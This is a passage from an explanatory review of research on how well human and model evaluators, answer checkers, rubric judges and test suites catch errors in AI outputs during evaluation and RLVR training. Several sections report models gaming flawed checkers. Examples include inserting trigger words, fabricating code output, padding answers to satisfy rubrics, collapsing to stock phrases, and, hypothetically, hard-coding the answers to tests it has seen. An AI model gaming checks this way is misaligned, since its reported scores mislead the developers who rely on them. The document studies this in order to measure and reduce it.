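| Right answers that evaluator rejects | 60 | 95 |

Because of the base-rate effect, the first evaluator's score rises by 35 points even though this evaluator catches no errors. The careful evaluator checks exactly as well as before, but now scores lower than someone who doesn't check at all. With these rates, that happens whenever the model is more than 87.5% accurate, because the careful evaluator then rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. The careful evaluator's rejections also become less reliable, with 82% justified for the weaker model and only 27% for the stronger one.

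The stronger model is still safer to use, since the careful evaluator accepts 15 of its wrong answers, compared with 120 of the weaker model's. The base-rate effect is a problem when someone has to find the remaining errors, or when a developer takes a high score as proof that evaluators can find them. A better measure is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On this measure, the first evaluator scores 50% and the second 80%, whichever model they judge.

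People may also check less carefully when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing that people monitoring for a signal become less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and as they monitor for longer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people supervising AI agents, whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the study calls this evidence suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and they remained so after seeing the previous round's outcome.

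### A score that gives errors equal weight

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes balanced verifiability, a measure that the base rate can't inflate. A rater judges each answer twice, first without the model's justification and then with it. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is correct and on the rater's first verdict.

| Cell | Model's answer | Verdict without the justification | Cell's score |
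|---|---|---|---|
| FP (false positive) | Wrong | Accepted | Share rejected with the justification |
| TN (true negative) | Wrong | Rejected | Share rejected with the justification |
| FN (false negative) | Right | Rejected | Share accepted with the justification |
| TP (true positive) | Right | Accepted | Share accepted with the justification |

The balanced score is the plain average of the four:

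$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}})$$

A rater who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two cells and 1 in the others, so the total is 0.5 however accurate the model is.

Human judgements at this scale would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues used three small language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as raters. To check these raters against people, they recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The students judged answers to 40 competition problems, ten from each cell, and had up to four minutes for each. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the justifications clearly didn't help much, probably because these students could often work out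 the answer themselves.

Students and language models agreed moderately, with Cohen's kappa values of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), though the paper describes this agreement as high. The raters could reason briefly before judging an answer alone, but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw a justification. A rater may therefore have changed its verdict because it had no chance to reason, so the scores are better for comparing models than for measuring the effect of a justification.

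### What each stage of training changed

Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through their training. Each started as a base model, learned to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Zhu and colleagues don't identify the last stage, but the developers' documents show that it was RLVR for both models. Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B* model card lists the final version as RLVR, trained with GRPO and no reward model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 7B had RLVR after DPO, on mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The last stage therefore shows the effect of adding a correctness reward after preference training.

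On GSM8K, the grade-school problems, Tulu's accuracy rose by 0.56 between the base model and the final one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability stayed flat while accuracy soared. Their appendix gives a more mixed picture. In the same case the balanced score rose from 0.737 to 0.839, and it rose for both models on all four benchmarks they report. Averaging those eight cases, with the two cells for right answers weighted equally and the two for wrong answers likewise, gives these changes in percentage points:

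| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +17.4 | +8.9 | +1.3 |
| Right answers accepted | +14.8 | +6.5 | −0.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | +0.9 | −3.9 | +1.5 |
| Balanced score | +7.9 | +1.3 | +0.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from raters recognising right answers more often. They got no better at rejecting wrong answers, and preference training made them worse at it in all eight cases. The largest fall was in Tulu's FP cell on GSM8K, from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, which removes cues that would have revealed errors. That fits the figures, since raters accepted more of both right and wrong answers.

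However, the errors also changed. Zhu and colleagues compared all the errors each version made, not only those on questions both versions got wrong, so the later version's errors may have been harder to spot. The four cells control for this only roughly, because they sort wrong answers into two levels of difficulty.

After training with the correctness reward, raters rejected slightly more wrong answers in seven of the eight cases, and the Tulu cell that had fallen to 0.602 recovered to 0.656. But these changes are too small to count as an improvement. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so at 88% accuracy the final Tulu model gave about 24 wrong answers on GSM8K, divided between two cells. If half were in the FP cell, its score would have a standard error of about 14 points. The paper also gives 0.506 and 0.424 for the same model in the same cell, a wider spread than the drop it attributes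 to preference training. The final stage raised average accuracy by only 1.3 points, so these results don't show what happens when a correctness reward greatly improves a model, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

### Explanations from stronger models

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models, and the most accurate tended to have the lowest balanced scores. The mathematics results are weak evidence. Qwen3 was 97.8% accurate on GSM8K, so it made only four or five errors, and a couple of mistakes in the answer key could greatly change its balanced score.

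There were more errors to study on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Grok-4 got about 57 of the 200 questions wrong. When raters had rejected a wrong answer without seeing an explanation, they still rejected it only 20% of the time after reading Grok-4's explanation, compared with 84% for OLMo 2 7B's. A rater therefore usually did worse with Grok-4's explanation than by reasoning alone, though the raters were small models that may have deferred to a stronger one. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the pattern, with 90% accuracy on MATH-500 and the highest balanced score of the seven, 0.833.

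Like the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, this one can't isolate the effect of a correctness reward.

### People reading a correctness-trained model's reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had people judge answers from DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on correctness rewards. The questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve such problems, so they depended on what they were shown. Each condition had 25 people, who each judged four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

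| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown. R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. With R1's reasoning, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as with arguments on both sides. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments on both sides, but the 7-point difference from the baseline could be chance because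 each condition had only about 100 wrong answers.

Participants judged R1's answers more accurately when they found its reasoning unhelpful. In those cases, they accepted 36% of the answers and their verdicts were right 67% of the time. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% and were right 56% of the time. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments, so only the results for the full reasoning show how people respond to text from a correctness-trained model.

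Palod and colleagues didn't test an earlier version of R1, so their study can't show whether correctness rewards made its errors easier or harder to spot. The best human evidence on that question is still the 2024 experiments by Kirchner and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. Kirchner's contractors got worse at judging solutions as training went on, while Wen's team found that a correctness reward misled people much less than a proxy reward did.

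No human study published since then appears to directly compare a correctness reward with a learned reward. The closest is *RLHS* (2025), which compares a model trained on people's immediate reactions to its advice with one trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. Users were marginally more satisfied at first with the model trained on immediate reactions. Hindsight feedback is closer to the truth than a first impression, but it still isn't a check of correctness.

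### Which errors people miss

Other studies have used models whose training is mixed or undisclosed, and researchers often inserted the errors deliberately. These studies show how people read reasoning in general, so any conclusion drawn from them about models trained on correctness is an inference.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one piece of reasoning each about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. They had put an error into some of the pieces and left the others intact. Participants said whether they saw an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

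| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest fault to notice, and also the most common one the researchers found in the unedited reasoning of six models. Rewards that check only the final answer don't penalise skipped steps, but nobody has yet measured whether correctness training makes them more frequent.

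A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but barely changed their trust or agreement. If a reader would report an error half the time in neutral wording, the estimated rate with confident wording is about 38%. Asking users how much they trust a system would therefore not reveal that they are reporting fewer errors.

People are also poor judges of which format helps them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 participants solutions written by GPT-5 in six formats, some with one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution opened with a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned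 format, 26% against 22%. Each format's figures rest on at most 50 judgements, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Rewarding a model for using the format people prefer could still push it away from the one that helps them find errors.

### Assistance without a verdict

An AI assistant can help people check another model's output, but people also tend to follow the assistant's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with sentences written by Gemini models. Their assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict on whether a sentence was accurate. Ten separate groups of about 72 people checked sentences, either without help or with different parts of the assistant's output.

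The main comparison covered 280 sentences that the assistant was least sure about. When its verdict was right, people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Showing people only the search results and quoted evidence, without the assistant's verdict, worked better. When the hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

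Jain and colleagues also reduced the base-rate problem by sending people only the 280 uncertain cases out of 1,918 sentences. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of the uncertain ones, so the people checking them often met errors. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when a majority vote of people with evidence decided the uncertain cases and the assistant decided the rest.

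After more practice, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences. Showing them the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found less to gain from human judgement. It tested more than 420 people on knowledge, long texts, factual claims and deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Across the full test set, the model was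 wrong and most people were right on 8.9% of questions, which limits how many errors people could correct even if they always knew when to overrule the model.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make the justifications themselves more useful. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered the balanced score on GSM8K for all three models tested. Hedging the answers in which a model had least confidence barely helped. Two methods that added information did better:

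- *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares a response with several other responses to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. On mathematics it raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083, mainly because raters rejected more wrong answers. It did not work reliably on factual questions, where Tulu's score on one benchmark fell by 0.069.
- *Oracle-rephrase* splits a justification into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one, and inserts a note beside any claim that fails or can't be verified. On factual questions it raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

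The second result is partly expected, because a note that marks a claim as incorrect gives the rater much of the verdict. Writing such notes also requires a checker that knows more than the model being checked, which may not exist for the strongest models. Reflect-and-rephrase needs only extra samples, but it will miss an error that all the samples share. The evidence for both methods comes from language-model raters, so the methods' effect on people is unknown.

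## What does an answer checker let through?

A "ground-truth" reward comes from a checker, and checkers make mistakes. An answer matcher rewards a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. It can also accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The harm from these errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

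Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often solutions with the right final answer contain a mistake. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K and had people look for the first major mistake in solutions that ended in the right number. They compared outcome feedback, which depends only on the final answer, with process feedback, which depends on the steps. Their training method was simpler than PPO or GRPO. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a filter or reward model chose among them, and the model learned to imitate the chosen ones. At test time it again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

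| Training | Picked at test time by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with mistaken reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions, then final-answer check | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions, then a reward model trained on final answers | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
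| Worked solutions, then a reward model trained on steps | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training with only the final-answer check produced almost as many correct answers as training on worked solutions, but left more mistakes in the reasoning. The 19.8% rate of mistaken reasoning is imprecise. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. Adding the check after training on worked solutions hardly changed the rate of mistaken reasoning.

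The reward models sharply reduced reasoning mistakes, even the one trained only on final answers. Its scores agreed better with people's labels for individual steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Most of the improvement came from picking among 96 solutions, which brought the rate of reasoning mistakes down to 4.4% even without reinforcement learning.

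Later researchers asked whether RLVR makes reasoning sounder as a side effect. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and had GPT-4o label the errors in its solutions, such as false premises and arithmetic slips. They call a solution coherent if its answer is right and it contains none of these errors. They distinguish this from validity, which requires the whole argument to be logically sound. On problems that only the trained model got right, about 85% of its solutions were coherent. The base model scored 0% on these problems by definition, because its answers were wrong. The comparison is fairer on problems that both models got right, where coherence improved to as much as 96%.

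GPT-4o's labels matched human ones 57.8% of the time. The test set had 100 solutions without errors and 25 for each of four error types, so a grader that always reported no error would have scored 50%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coherence improved, and it didn't measure validity.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. It proposes a stricter version of pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The argument depends on sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If, to use invented numbers, sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 15%, an answer check rewards sound reasoning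 six times as often, so training favours it even though nothing inspects the steps.

Many rewarded solutions can still be unsound. If only a tenth of the model's attempts at a hard problem use sound reasoning, 60% of the rewarded solutions are unsound. The incentive to reason soundly disappears when a shortcut works as well as the real method, as it may on multiple-choice questions whose wording reveals the answer.

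More recently, *ContextRL* (2026) trained a model on questions that combine text and images. The model gave about 230,000 responses in one pass through the training data. A reward model with additional context classified 20,600 of them (8.9%) as right answers with mistaken reasoning and accepted about another 112,000. If all the accepted responses had the right answer, roughly 15% of the right answers came with mistaken reasoning, which is in the same range as the GSM8K figures from 2022. This count relies on a model's judgement instead of human raters.

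Formal proof checkers avoid this by checking every step. But they establish only that a proof proves its formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes an audit of five benchmarks for the proof checker Lean that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included vacuous statements, which made scores too high, and unprovable statements, which made scores too low.

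### Wrong verdicts on answers

Rule-based checkers use fixed rules to match answers as text, numbers or algebraic expressions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they accept only 86–93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of right answers. In an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

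What a checker accepts depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored ones but written differently. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers, and one configuration accepted answers that were off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

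Developers can instead ask a language model whether an answer matches the stored one. This handles unusual formats better but tends to let more wrong answers through. On MATH-500, one study found that a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model checker produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

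Some model-based checkers also accept responses that contain no answer. When a response was only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, the false positive rate averaged 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models are old, and the figures don't show how current ones would do.

### When the errors are random

Let a be the checker's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and b its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. In terms of the correctness reward $R^*$,

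$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = a + (1 - a - b)\,R^*$$

Adding the constant a to every reward doesn't affect training, because the advantage subtracts the average reward. Training does depend on the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, which shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.7.

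GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If checker errors only made every reward smaller, this division would undo the damage. But they also add variation that has nothing to do with correctness. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, in a large group, the gap changes as follows:

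| Share of right answers | Gap with a perfect checker | Gap with the noisy checker | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

On very easy and very hard questions, normalisation therefore leaves less than the 70% that J alone would suggest. Training still moves in the right direction. When only 10% of answers are right, the checker accepts 8 right and 9 wrong answers out of every 100. More than half the rewarded answers are wrong, but a right answer is eight times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded.

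Rad and colleagues predict that accuracy will rise during training if J is above zero, drift if J is zero and fall if J is negative. In their experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the model switched from improving to getting worse at the predicted point. They conclude that, as long as J stays above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

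That summary assumes a lot of training. By their equations, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth therefore requires training for about three times as long in the first case and ten times as long in the second. *Checking the Checkers* notes that with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training settles at a point that depends on J, so running it longer may not close the gap.

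Small groups cause a further loss. Suppose one of eight responses is right. With b = 0.2, the checker has a one-in-five chance of rejecting it, which would leave the group with no correct example to reinforce. With a = 0.1, the checker has a 52% chance of rewarding at least one of the seven wrong responses. *TinyV* (2025) examined false negatives during GRPO training. It tracked how many questions still had both accepted and rejected responses, because a question whose responses are all accepted or all rejected provides no training signal. It then added a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. This raised accuracy by 2.6–2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%.

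### Is it worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one?

J is the theory's main measure of a checker, but two checkers with the same J can have different effects. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model reached 20.8% with a clean checker. When J was 0.3, it reached 16.0% if most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6% if most were false positives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, however, found that false negatives did more damage on GSM8K.

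The formula J/σ may explain why the results conflict. A checker whose only error is accepting 30% of wrong answers has a J of 0.7, as does one whose only error is rejecting 30% of right answers. When 10% of the model's answers are right, the gap in advantage is 1.45 with the first checker and 2.74 with the second. When 90% are right, the two figures swap. False positives should therefore do more harm than false negatives on problems a model mostly fails, and less on problems it mostly solves. The Python model failed most of its problems even after clean training, while GSM8K is easy for many models. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and other differences between the experiments could also account for the conflict.

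Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, each between 5% and 50%, on programming problems. In ten pairs of runs, the two rates were swapped. The run with more false negatives reached a higher peak score in six pairs, the run with more false positives did in three, and one pair tied. Most of the differences were under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly every combination was run only once. Plesner and colleagues conclude that their results don't show either type of error to be generally preferable.

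### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model can't exploit a checker's random errors, because no change in what it writes makes them more likely. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word, and reinforcement learning can make that feature more common.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct response, but also any response that contains a certain word. At the start, 5% of the model's responses contain the word, and all of them are wrong. Of the other responses, 20% are right. The checker looks excellent, with a false positive rate of about 6% and a J of 0.94. But a response with the word always gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every response contains it, the checker accepts everything, J is zero and learning stops.

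Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this kind of experiment on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They put different errors into an otherwise perfect checker and trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting right answers written in a common mathematical format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English caused only a longer delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

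False positives were worse. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the larger model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote Python-like code and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution. Responses that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic.

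To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give responses containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because the part of the reward that reflected actual correctness discouraged them.

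A checker with a lower error rate did not always give better results. When one checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, accuracy reached a plateau. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side gave worse results, especially for the larger model, even though it started with fewer false positives. A one-sided error rewards a model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

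The researchers also replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it on every other step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Sums with planted errors are a simplified setting, but models have also learned to exploit similar flaws in real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which the judge accepted stock opening phrases, and 94.26% of outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:". But training does not always amplify a systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not make models more likely to write the wrong programs that naturally weak test suites accept.

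### A high score for worse explanations

A checker's errors are usually hard to measure, because computing the correct answer for every response is impractical. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the correct answer exactly. An access policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model must state the decision and cite the features that explain it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out which features determine each decision.

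The exact reward is an F1 score minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cites. This is a process reward because it grades the reasons as well as the decision.

The researchers first taught a four-billion-parameter model the task by imitation, after which it had a true score of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. They then trained copies of it for 150 steps with different checkers. Some rows below show two runs.

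| Checker used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.667, 0.639 |

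With the exact reward, the average true score rose to 0.871. The sufficiency checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so a model can always pass by citing nearly every feature. In the first of two runs with this checker, its score on the held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. If three features decide a case and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.55, but the sufficiency checker still gives it the maximum score.

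In that run, training with the sufficiency checker produced a score 0.204 lower than exact training did. About two thirds of that gap was improvement that only exact training achieved, and the rest was a decline from the starting score under the sufficiency checker.

A checker that graded only the decision, as most RLVR does, failed differently, because the model already made the right decision almost every time. All the responses in a group therefore usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The true score ended at 0.714, close enough to 0.731 that the difference could be chance.

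Low reported scores could be as misleading as high ones. The checker with a missing rule gave scores of only 0.619 and 0.458 at the end of its two runs, yet it trained the model about as well as the exact reward did. Its scores were wrong, but it mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing, before training, how often a checker scores the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency checker did so 20.8% of the time and the one with a missing rule 4.2%. If developers must choose, the researchers advise using a checker that scores too low over one that scores too high.

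The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more runs with different software, some of which also used a different model. The checker did harm in all ten, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original setup. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

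### Grading against a rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single answer to match. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

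The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three models rejected.

| | Weak judge, medicine | Strong judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
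| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, as a share of all criteria | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, but its errors were of the same kinds, in similar proportions. In 36.0% of errors, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response covered only some of them. In 34.6% it credited something the response only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic.

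The strong judge still let some problems through because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training with the strong judge on the medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

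The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to verified correctness and things it should avoid. A model could therefore score higher by adding relevant-looking material than by removing errors. As training went on, responses became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix this, so the evidence that the weighting caused it is only correlational.

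Results were more favourable on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Scores peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of their gain, but kept improving with the strong judge. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, with 76.1% of their weight on things to include, so it may reward some of the same padding. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but no human compared the trained and original models. Each setup had only one training run.

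Rubrics create another difficulty for anyone who tries to monitor a judge during training. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a checker that covers only one requirement of a task. An obvious test is whether it scores successful responses above failed ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. If q is the share of failures that already meet the checker's requirement,

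$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

A_own is the AUC against failures that break the requirement, and A_cross is the AUC against failures that meet it but fail for another reason. A perfect checker of the requirement can't separate successes from those other failures, so its A_cross is 0.5. As the model learns to meet the requirement consistently, q approaches 1 and even this checker's overall AUC approaches 0.5.

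Cieślak and Łubiński saw this on GSM8K with a checker that tested whether the model had put its answer in the required format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 42% to 98%, and the checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. But the checker still ranked successes above badly formatted responses 99.5% of the time. A developer who thought the lower AUC meant the checker was failing might retrain it on the model's latest responses. Those contain very few formatting errors, so the retrained checker could lose the ability to recognise them. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on responses that fail the requirement it checks, and keeping examples of such responses in its training data.

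## What happens in programming, where tests stand in for correctness?

A correct program must handle every input it could receive, and there are usually far too many to test. Passing the tests is therefore only evidence that a program is correct, and how strong that evidence is depends on which inputs the tests cover. Like an answer matcher, a test suite can accept wrong programs and reject right ones. It also has its own weakness, because a model working inside a software project can often read the tests and sometimes change them.

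### Testing a leap-year function

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 counts only if it is also divisible by 400. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes easy tests on 2023 and 2024 but fails a test on 1900, which was not a leap year.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and GRPO compares them. The table gives each program's advantage. Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive.

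| What the program checks | Programs | Tests on 2023 and 2024 | With 1900 added | With 2000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 2 | +0.38 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | +0.38 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Divisible by 4 | 4 | +0.38 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| Nothing (always answers "leap year") | 1 | −2.65 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

With two tests, training reinforces the divisible-by-4 shortcut as strongly as the full rule, and twice as many programs use the shortcut as the full rule. The shortcut fails the test on 1900, so adding that test makes training favor the full rule. A program that rejects every century year still passes, however, and fails only when the test on 2000 is added. If the developer gave partial credit for each test passed, the shortcut would still receive three quarters of the full reward.

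A program that passes all four tests may still be useless. It could store the answers for the four tested years and return "not a leap year" for every other year. A model is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but it easily could if it had seen the tests.

### How many passing programs are wrong?

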